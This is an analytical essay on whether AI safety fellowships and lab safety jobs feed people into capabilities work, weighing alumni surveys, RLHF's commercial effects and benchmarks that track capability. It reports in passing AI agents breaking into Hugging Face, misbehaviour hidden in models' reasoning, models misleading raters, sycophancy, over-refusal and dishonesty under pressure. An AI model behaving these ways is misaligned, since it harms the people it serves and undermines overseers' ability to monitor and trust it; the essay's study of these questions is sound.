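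Diverting a researcher from capabilities to safety also does not noticeably slow capabilities unless the researcher is exceptional. In the imaginary world, moving one average researcher raises safety effort by 0.1% and lowers capabilities effort by 0.005%, so about 95% of the improvement in the ratio of safety to capabilities effort comes from the gain to safety. Recruiting an equally good physicist who had no plans to work on AI would improve the ratio almost as much.

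80,000 Hours now tries to reach lab staff directly. Its 2026 web page *What should you do next?* first asks visitors whether they work at a frontier AI company, and it gives examples of people who used their position at one to influence AI. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Both careers show that lab experience can be useful elsewhere, but neither of them built models at OpenAI, so their moves are weak evidence of diversion from capabilities work. Bengio's letter to lab staff is more direct, but it is too recent to judge by its results.

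### What safety researchers can do inside a lab

The argument that leakage is real but worth accepting depends heavily on the work that safety researchers can do only at a lab. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* sets out a stronger version of the Anthropic founders' case for studying large models, which adds that some safety techniques work only at that scale.

Kidd takes a more selective view, which makes the access argument strong for some research but weak for a good deal of the rest. He told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers who study the inner workings of models don't need the newest ones, because freely available models are now about as capable as the best were not long ago. Other questions do need stronger models. Researchers could not properly test whether debate between AIs helps a human judge reach the truth until models could debate well. They also need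 a range of models to find out when a weaker one can no longer supervise a stronger one.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote an open letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It gives examples of their work at the company that needed inside access. Korbak investigated why misbehaviour had become harder to detect from the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR is an outside organisation, but its investigation relied on someone inside OpenAI who knew the systems.

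Influence over a lab's decisions is harder to demonstrate. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities obtained clarifications and commitments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so support for the appeal extended to senior staff. But people that senior already had influence, and the statement asked the government to act. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, thinks that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because falling behind is so damaging. If he is right, persuading one's managers that a risk is real may not change what they do.

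Insiders can also lose their influence quickly. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI used to encourage staff to disagree openly and to consult independent safety organisations, and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to do either. They deny being the source of a leak and say they followed the working norms of the time. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, also reported their fear of a chilling effect. Korbak and colleagues are describing their own dismissal, so their account is not neutral, but it shows how much an insider's work depends on the employer's goodwill.

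Safety researchers' bargaining power inside labs may not last. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that a threat to resign works only while a lab would struggle to replace the person. Junior safety researchers become easier to replace as AI takes over more of their work, and the essay suggests that safety talent may stay scarce for only 12 to 18 months. Losing this bargaining power would reduce the value of placing people inside labs to influence them. If AI takes over junior capabilities work at a similar rate, fewer safety recruits might also move into capabilities jobs.

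A trainee who works on pretraining provides none of these benefits. The access argument can justify the risk that a safety researcher will later change teams, but that risk has to be weighed against the safety work she does before then.

### Safety methods that move with staff

A researcher who changes labs may bring knowledge of how to test a model for deception as well as how to train it. Among the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. A lab that hires from all three should learn something about safety from each.

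But safety methods can often spread without anyone changing jobs. Before the three joined OpenAI, they had started a joint position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, with contributors from across the industry. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which ties safety measures to what a model can do, led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year or so. By 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published such policies, which their rivals could read.

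Labs try hard to keep capabilities know-how secret, so a job move may be one of the few ways for it to get out. This weakens the two-way argument, because a lab that hires a researcher may gain unpublished training methods, along with safety methods it could have read about anyway. The argument works better for practical skills, such as knowing when a test result is misleading, and for habits, such as asking outsiders to check a model before release, because these are hard to learn from a paper. Even so, a new employee can't establish such a habit if the managers don't want it.

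### How 80,000 Hours and other supporters treat the risk

In its advice to individuals, 80,000 Hours says that the great majority of jobs at frontier companies, including those in marketing and fundraising, probably speed up progress towards transformative AI. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up that progress, and it considers making models larger the worst kind. It expects fine-tuning a finished model or building products with it to matter less, though good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

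80,000 Hours doesn't treat the rule as absolute. It gives two reasons why faster progress might sometimes reduce risk. An unusually responsible company could keep less careful ones from taking the lead. And if the supply of computing power keeps growing while research slows down, developers might later make a sudden leap that gives society less time to adapt. Both are possible, but people could use them to justify almost any capabilities job. In a reply to a critic, quoted in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, 80,000 Hours said that even a lab job outside safety could be the best next step for some of its readers. So it has knowingly accepted that some readers will take such jobs, in return for the experience and influence they gain.

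In 2025, 80,000 Hours committed itself more heavily to AI. It decided to focus on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can) because it thought companies might plausibly build it by 2030. In its 2026 guide to building the field, 80,000 Hours considers harmful outcomes of recruiting much rarer than good ones. It reasons that recruiters mostly prompt people to think about their careers, that people tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them, and that one bad impression rarely puts anyone off for good. These are sensible answers to the worry about giving bad advice, but they don't address the case of a trainee who follows good advice, joins a safety team and moves to pretraining two years later.

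Others who fund or run such programmes base their case more on how much AI has changed. One grantmaker who supports recruitment argued in 2026 that companies and investors now put so much money and effort into AI that safety programmes can add little to the excitement, whatever they did in the past. The grantmaker also doubted that the world would have gained much useful time without the safety movement, and thought it would have faced the dangers with less understanding of them. The argument about current investment is persuasive for general enthusiasm, since students can easily learn that AI is important without a safety course. It is less persuasive for skilled labour, because the labs' enormous budgets also show how much they want more good researchers.

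Some supporters prefer to judge each programme separately. One distinguishes programmes that mostly send people to places with strong incentives to build more powerful AI from those that help people understand what is happening and explain it to others. On this view, it would be a sign of success if a programme produced few new lab employees.

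## Where people trained in AI safety end up working

Few programmes have published records of where their trainees work, and all of these records have large gaps.

### The 2024 MATS survey

In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had been through its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, where control means getting useful work safely out of an AI system that may not be trustworthy. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. In total, 78% were working on alignment or control, while 1.4% said they were working or interning on AI capabilities.

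The 1.4% is one person out of 72 respondents. About 15 other alumni were doing neither alignment nor capabilities work. One of them was a postdoctoral researcher in another subject who thought about alignment in their spare time.

MATS first published a capabilities figure of 7%, based on five people, then corrected it to 1.4%. Two of the five hadn't finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey's scope. Two of the remaining three replied in September 2024, too late to be included in the data behind the published statistics. MATS calculated that adding those two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but considered this misleading because several other alumni had also replied late. This objection is fair, since including every late reply would bring the share somewhat below 4.1%, but it would still be well above 1.4%.

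The count is even less certain because of how the three people described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work.

Alumni who answer a survey from a safety programme are probably more attached to the field than those who ignore it. If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all, and 85 of them didn't reply. Let r be the share of those 85 who were doing capabilities work. Then:

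true share = (1 + 85r) ÷ 157

If 10% of the people who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the true share is about 6%, four times the published 1.4%. If 20% did, it is about 11%. The published figure is right only if the people who didn't reply were no more likely to work on capabilities than those who replied.

People who never replied may have been more likely to work on capabilities. People who answer late often resemble those who never answer, and two of the late respondents said they did capabilities work, compared with one of the 72 who replied in time. If there were ten late replies altogether, 20% came from people doing capabilities work. But this evidence comes from only two people, one of whom may have been the person working on safety start-ups.

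### Newer figures from MATS

In 2024, 36 fellows stayed on after the main programme for a four-month extension. About five months after it ended, 18 of them answered follow-up questions. MATS found that 61% of those 18 were working full-time on AI safety and three (17%) had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. One person did get a technical job at a frontier lab, though not in safety.

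A sample of 18 is too small to give a rate, but the one case suggests how a trainee could end up in capabilities work without having planned to. At the end of the extension, 16 people had described their plans, and their second choices included technical jobs in capabilities and general engineering. MATS attributes the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs.

That shortage may be getting worse. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the safety field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70%. He also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, so the strongest candidates can still find safety jobs. The others may find it harder than the people in the 2024 survey did, and more of them may settle for a capabilities job.

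MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 replies. In every cohort, it counted at least 83% of respondents as working at an AI safety organisation and at least half as working at a frontier lab. These categories overlap, since a safety researcher at Google DeepMind could belong to both. MATS gives no separate figure for capabilities work. Nearly a third of the 106 had taken part in the summer 2025 programme, so they had had little time to look for a job.

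MATS treats the results of this survey as an upper limit on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply. For the same reason, the survey probably understates how many alumni have left AI safety.

In the January interview, Kidd said that 80% of the 446 former MATS fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, and that he thought about 98% had work of some kind. He included independent researchers living on grants in the 80%. That leaves about 18%, or 80 people, who had work outside AI safety. Some of them presumably write ordinary software or do unrelated research, so the share in openly acknowledged capabilities jobs should be well below 18%.

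This ceiling depends on who counts as working in safety. In a call for applications to an earlier programme, MATS said that 80% of people who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. The figure of 200 combines the labs with the organisations that inspect them, so it doesn't show how many alumni work at a lab where they could transfer to a pretraining team.

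### Clay's dataset of 647 fellows

Christopher Clay assembled a larger dataset for *Where do AI safety fellows go* by searching LinkedIn for past and current members of nine fellowships that could lead directly to employment. He found 647 people, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. Around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

Clay told a reader he estimated that 4.5% of fellows, or around 30, worked for frontier labs, not counting people explicitly on safety teams. This is the most direct published figure on the question, and about three times the capabilities share in the 2024 MATS survey.

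The 30 people aren't all capabilities researchers. Labs also employ staff in policy, security and communications, and someone from a governance fellowship could easily take one of those jobs. But the average covers very different programmes. GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell, which mainly prepare people for policy work or journalism, supplied 213 of the profiles. If all 30 people came from the other five fellowships, the share for those five would be 30 ÷ 434, or about 7%.

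Clay warns that he worked very quickly. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. He later told readers that he had no formal definition and was "eyeballing it a bit". He expects his results to be in the right range but doesn't consider them conclusive. A second person coding the same profiles might move several of the 30 into or out of the group, and a change of ten people would shift the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points.

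Clay could find only alumni who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thinks his profiles cover between a third and a half of them all. One reader pointed out that Clay had found 218 MATS fellows when MATS claimed 446. Some of the missing people might be senior safety researchers who had removed the fellowship to avoid unwanted messages. The reader thought it more likely that they had left the field and no longer saw any use in listing it. If so, the 80% is too high. The 4.5% is less clearly too low, because a frontier lab would recognise the name of a safety fellowship and a pretraining researcher would have little reason to hide it.

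About 11% of the fellows in the dataset did another fellowship afterwards, so some of those Clay counted as working in AI safety may still have been in training. Only 12% had done one before, from which Clay infers that the fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual series of safety programmes. Many of these recruits may already have been studying or practising machine learning, so the figure doesn't establish that fellowships bring new people into AI, though critics could read it that way.

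### Job titles and later moves

Surveys and online profiles rely on how people describe their own work. MATS told a reader that alumni on the labs' safety teams generally chose the alignment category, but some chose both alignment and capabilities, so two people with the same job could have given different answers.

Job titles are an especially poor guide to what people do when they put safety research into practice. A contributor to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, an online forum discussion, explains that frontier labs separate safety research from building its results into their products. An engineer in the second role has to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. She might reasonably say she works on safety, but part of her job is to keep the product competitive. The labs fill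 these roles largely with experienced engineers who already work there, so a survey taken soon after a fellowship would rarely find former fellows in them.

Some trainees have later moves in mind when they take a safety job. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to join an Anthropic team that builds "model organisms", which are models deliberately given flaws for researchers to study. This person mainly wanted to do useful alignment work but also hoped to gain engineering experience at a frontier lab, save money and build career capital. MATS would rightly count the job as safety work, and the person might stay in it for decades, but the experience would help them apply to a capabilities team.

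Anthropic's own fellowship leads to the company even more directly. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide, over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time, and many of the others took safety jobs elsewhere. If the cohort was as small as the company had planned, only about five people joined. The fellows' first jobs also don't show which teams they will be on in three years.

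Pay gives trainees a strong reason to join a lab, but much less reason to leave its safety team once they are there. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the labs pay safety researchers as well as anyone else, and that a junior software engineer might earn around $350,000 a year. He said research scientists at FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought this might have risen. A researcher there could double her pay by moving to a lab, whichever team she joined, but someone already on a lab's safety team wouldn't necessarily earn more by switching to pretraining.

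### Three researchers who moved

Lilian Weng moved from safety work towards capabilities work. She had been a safety lead at OpenAI, according to *Lilian Weng Rejoins OpenAI to Lead Recursive Self-Improvement AI Team*, a short online report, and later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. She left that company in July 2026, saying that the stress and workload were too much for her health and that she wanted a job with a narrower scope. OpenAI confirmed almost immediately that she was coming back, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. She was reportedly going to work on recursive self-improvement.

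A survey taken while Weng worked on safety at OpenAI would have correctly counted her as a safety researcher but missed what she did next. Her case is weak evidence of how often this happens to trainees, because she was a senior researcher whom several labs would have wanted. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes her return as one of many recent moves within a small group of elite researchers. Such researchers can choose their employer and their subject, whereas a recent fellow often takes the first good offer.

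Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR, an outside evaluator, and stayed in safety work. He argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. His move gave METR someone who had seen a lab's safety work from the inside. It didn't take anyone off a capabilities team, but it ended any chance that he would later change teams at Anthropic.

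Jacob Coxon gave up capabilities work. Nolan reported that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He feared that pressure to stay ahead of competitors would lead the company to compromise safety, though he hadn't seen it do so.

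Coxon's exit might count as a benefit of the pipeline if the safety movement's arguments helped persuade him. A survey of fellowship alumni would miss anyone who made a similar change but was never a fellow. The direct effect on capabilities is probably small, since Anthropic can hire another researcher. But his resignation post had over 115 million views within days and could influence many other careers.

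News reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of move is. Journalists write about famous researchers and dramatic resignations, but when an engineer transfers from a safety team to a pretraining team, the only public record may be a new line on her online profile.

### Comparing fellows with people who narrowly missed a place

Even a complete record of everyone's jobs would not show where they would have worked without the training. When MATS asked alumni what difference the programme had made, only 8% of those who had got past the first round of interviews for a job said it had contributed nothing to their progress. Many of the others said it had improved their skills or given them something to show employers. But people find it hard to judge how their lives would otherwise have gone, and the programme may have helped some of them get a job sooner without changing which field they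 entered.

In the 2024 survey, one respondent said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that doing so was a good thing. Another, who had been a machine-learning engineer, thought staying in that job would have made them a better engineer. If both later joined pretraining teams, the first person's work there would be mostly leakage, while the second might have ended up there anyway, possibly with stronger engineering skills.

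Clay says that several people who run fellowships want to know their programme's counterfactual effect, but that he hasn't worked out how to measure it. The most promising approach is to compare MATS fellows with people on the MATS waiting list. According to MATS, mentors ranked the applicants to their own research streams in summer 2026, so each mentor had a separate cutoff. The fairest comparison is therefore between applicants just above and just below the same mentor's cutoff.

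Researchers could look up alumni and rejected applicants after one, three and five years, using public profiles, papers and staff pages. They shouldn't rely on a survey, because rejected applicants have even less reason to answer than alumni do. Someone who doesn't know which group a person belongs to should classify each job, using a definition written in advance and a separate category for teams whose work is unclear.

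Some of the rejected applicants will get in later. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. Suppose that everyone in the accepted group does the fellowship and that 30% of the rejected group eventually do it too. The first decision then changes participation by only 70 percentage points. If 5% of the accepted group and 2% of the rejected group end up in capabilities work, the estimated effect of the fellowship is:

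(5% − 2%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

This applies to people whose participation depended on that first decision. If some rejected applicants do a different fellowship instead, the comparison measures the effect of MATS in particular, which may be smaller than the effect of safety training in general.

One cohort would be too small. With 60 people on each side of the line, rates of 5% and 2% would mean three people and about one, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten cohorts would give 600 people on each side, and the same rates would then mean 30 people and 12, which would rarely happen by chance. At three cohorts a year, MATS could collect that many in a little over three years, but the researchers would then have to wait several more years to see later job changes.

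The result might favour MATS. If more of the rejected applicants went into capabilities work, that would be good evidence that the fellowship draws people away from it, at least among borderline applicants. This would not necessarily apply to the strongest fellows, because they would have had more choices without the fellowship and could contribute much more to either safety or capabilities.

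## Whether safety expertise helps to build more powerful models

How useful a trainee is to a capabilities team depends partly on what her safety training taught her.

The engineer from the bank leaves her fellowship with better general machine-learning skills, which contribute to the labour-supply channel. These skills are probably most of what a recent trainee has to offer, because a twelve-week project is mostly programming and experiments, whatever its subject.

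She may also know safety methods that improve products, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers. If the methods are public, they also contribute to the labour-supply channel, because knowing them simply makes her a more useful recruit. If she learned unpublished tricks for making them work and takes those to a rival, the tricks contribute to the knowledge-transfer channel. Product teams can also copy a method from the safety team or from a paper, and the result is a capabilities externality.

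A recruit can learn confidential details of how a lab trains its models only on the job, and this knowledge contributes only to the knowledge-transfer channel. Workers in other industries do carry such know-how between employers.

### Training a model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also improved products. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to teach an AI system tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices. The robot then practised whatever the reward model scored highly, while people kept comparing new clips.

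The reward model gives the two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂. It then predicts the person's choice like this:

chance of preferring clip 1 = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and if the scores are 2 and 1, the higher-scoring option has a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The robot learned its backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

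In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3. They worked with OpenAI's alignment team, so this counts as safety research. First, contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the rankings were used to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

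Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They chose InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's original training did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

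This result makes the capabilities externality look larger than it was, because the contractors were judging how well each answer suited a customer's request. The small model didn't acquire all of the large one's knowledge, and RLHF lowered scores on some public tests of reading and translation until the team adjusted the training. RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. It also had safety benefits, since InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a text. But InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for biased answers.

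RLHF could still have sped up capabilities a good deal by making models easier to sell.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, who led part of this work at OpenAI before leaving in early 2021, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to build the basic method before they could study its failures, such as a model that learns to mislead the people rating it. More ambitious proposals, including debate between AIs, use many of the same techniques. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt.

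He considered the harm small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, he said, and the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner.

One critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added around $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to the free, easy-to-use chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model. He thought people hadn't noticed how good language models had become and would have found out soon anyway.

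Christiano and the critic disagreed less about investment than it first appeared. The critic counted $200 billion to $500 billion of total investment, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5% to that. Christiano estimated that advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic thought the delay would have been closer to 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. If imitation would have worked nearly as well, RLHF's share of Christiano's smaller estimate could be only days.

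So a lot depends on how good the alternative was. Christiano cited two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which used reinforcement learning. The comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters warned that the two models might also differ in their underlying data. InstructGPT provides a better comparison, because OpenAI also trained a version that only imitated the contractors' answers. Contractors preferred the full method about 73% of the time, a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests, though this doesn't show how many fewer people would have used a ChatGPT trained by imitation. A company without RLHF would presumably also have paid for more and better examples.

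Christiano thought his critics' best argument would be that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train large language models at all. On that argument, their general skill and effort mattered more than any safety method they invented, so the labour-supply channel is the bigger worry.

### Whether others would soon have found the method

Defenders of safety research often say that if a method is useful enough to speed up AI, other people would soon have found it. Some evidence from RLHF supports this. Christiano and colleagues listed earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, some of it from 2011, and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work published in 2012 and 2014. Their main advance was making it work with modern neural networks. By 2021, other teams had also trained language models to follow instructions using existing collections of language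 tasks, called FLAN and T0. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these collections, it performed only slightly worse than OpenAI's own imitation-trained model.

The critic answered that before ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Dario Amodei was an author of the 2017 paper, and Amanda Askell, who worked on InstructGPT, had joined Anthropic by the time its results appeared. If the critic is right, RLHF spread mainly through people who had used it, even though the method had been public since 2017. That would make it an example of the knowledge-transfer channel as well as a capabilities externality. But the other labs may not have wanted RLHF yet. Christiano's team worked on it before it had much commercial value, and he thinks others would have adopted it once it did.

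Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have made no difference either way. He replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", which is true of the harm as well as the benefit. Suppose safety researchers develop a method two years before anyone else would have, and that it speeds up AI research by 3% while only they have made it available. Then:

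progress brought forward = 24 months × 0.03 ≈ 0.7 months, or about three weeks

The safety benefit of having the method early also lasts only two years. Christiano's case is stronger if safety researchers learned a lot from RLHF while it had little commercial value, because they would then have gained several years while the industry gained much less.

The best evidence would be a second team that developed the same method without hiring anyone from the first or reading its work. The time between the two developments would give a rough estimate of how much time the first team saved everyone else. It would also help to know how long rivals took to adopt the method once it was public, and how well their best alternative worked by then. Researchers could learn much of this from labs' internal records, but labs have little reason to publish them.

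### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

RLHF is a single case, and people remember it because it worked so well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for overlap between safety and capabilities across the field by checking whether more capable models also do better on safety tests.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most (the first principal component), which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if they are reversed. The capability tests had an average correlation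 of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

In these results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used to study how people can supervise stronger AIs) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
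| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

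Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on these tests by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. The low correlations are less certain than the high ones, because with only 26 models a correlation of 30% in either direction could easily be chance.

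The study shows that making models more capable raises many safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable. For example, someone could improve a model's TruthfulQA score by correcting a few popular myths, without affecting its mathematical ability. But if funders judge researchers by a test like this, the researchers have a reason to work on general improvements, which gives them experience that a capabilities team would value.

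One of the tests, GPQA, has since become a standard measure of capability. This set of graduate-level science questions was meant to help people study how to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found a 78% correlation between GPQA scores and capability. Two years later, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA simply to measure what models know.

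### Newer studies of the overlap

The models that Ren and colleagues tested are far out of date, but newer studies support their general finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept 48 for their main analysis. Scores on some tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

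Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so these tests mostly measured how cautious a model was.

The result for bias seems to conflict with the earlier study, which found mostly low correlations, but the correlation depends heavily on the questions. The BBQ test describes a social situation and asks about the people in it. Ren and colleagues found that its scores had a 77% correlation with capability when the text contained the answer, and −37% when it didn't. Desai and colleagues found that overall accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning ability than to other tests of bias.

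Wang and colleagues found that the correlation with general knowledge also depends on the choice of score. They asked models to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions were unsafe. The correlation was 71% for a score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 16% for the share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe. The second correlation had been 85% with their first nine models, so studies of a few models can be badly misleading.

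A better test can measure safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, so greater factual accuracy alone doesn't earn a good score. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). Researchers working on this kind of honesty therefore can't rely on larger models to solve the problem.

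### Which research areas help capabilities most

Preference training has most clearly helped capabilities, as InstructGPT showed. A trainee who has worked on it could be useful to a product team from her first day. But frontier labs have used these methods for years, so she is much less likely to bring them something new than someone who left OpenAI in 2021 was.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a weaker record of making models more powerful. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes two designs for language models, H3 and Hyena, that drew on research into induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. The author doubts that either design will bring advanced AI much closer, but takes the risk of publishing such research more seriously because of them. *Assessing skeptical views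 of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, credits close study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements". Some of that study was informal analysis by people trying to build better models, so safety research deserves only part of the credit. One defender of interpretability says it has so far had almost no side effects on capabilities, and asks critics to name a major advance that depended on it. H3 and Hyena don't really qualify, though useful insights could also spread inside a lab without being published.

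Dangerous-capability evaluations are designed to measure capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. The large negative correlations for WMDP fit this, since models that know more in general also know more about weapons. One critic thinks METR speeds up progress more than people there recognise, but the critic gave no figures, and there is no direct evidence of how much these evaluations speed up AI. An evaluator who moves to a capabilities team would at least know how to tell whether a model has really improved, which every such team needs.

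For theoretical work, such as mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason, the only evidence is opinion. One writer defends this work by arguing that companies have little reason to pay for research that everyone can use and that helps only with much more advanced systems, so theorists mostly add safety research that nobody else would have done. The same writer worries that a theory might one day supply the last step needed to make a dangerous system reliable enough to sell. Others think safety theorists have already sped up AI by working out what advanced systems might look like, which gave the founders of AI companies something to aim for. A new trainee is unlikely to have such influence. If she moved from theory to a pretraining team, she would mostly bring mathematical ability, which the lab could also get by hiring a physicist with no background in AI safety.

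## What workers carry from one employer to the next

Economists have long studied how workers in other industries take know-how with them when they change jobs. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, remarked that people who change employers spread information. Many economists have repeated the idea since, but few have followed knowledge from one firm to another, according to Maliranta, Mohnen and Rouvinen (2008), in *Is Inter-Firm Labor Mobility a Channel of Knowledge Spillovers?*

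### Following knowledge between firms

Patents name their inventors and cite earlier inventions. If an engineer's name appears on one company's patents and later on another's, she has presumably changed jobs, and researchers can check whether her new employer then cites her old employer's patents more often. Almeida and Kogut (1999) tracked the moves of major patent holders in the semiconductor industry. According to Maliranta and colleagues, the study found that these moves influenced how knowledge spread within a region. In Silicon Valley especially, knowledge seemed to stay local and to travel with people who changed jobs there.

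Studies that track job changes through patents miss engineers who move and never patent again. *Labor Mobility and Patenting Propensity* (2015), a post on the patent-law blog Written Description, warns that this biases the sample, which includes only people who kept inventing at their new firm. Some newer studies avoid the problem by linking patents to official employment records, which also cover workers who never patent.

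A patent citation doesn't prove that anyone learned anything, because firms in the same field cite each other anyway and patent examiners add some citations. Babina also points out in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers* that many innovative firms don't patent at all. The know-how that frontier labs guard most closely, such as how to mix training data, would probably never appear in a patent.

### Which hires bring something new

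When a firm gains knowledge by recruiting experts from other firms, economists call it "learning by hiring." Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, statistically analyzed the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with an engineer if her new firm depended less on its own past technology, if her expertise was very different from the firm's, and if she worked outside the firm's main field.

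This makes sense, because a firm that already knows most of what a new hire knows gains little from her beyond her labour. The method may exaggerate the pattern, though, because a firm that already cited her old employer heavily could learn a lot from her without its citations changing much.

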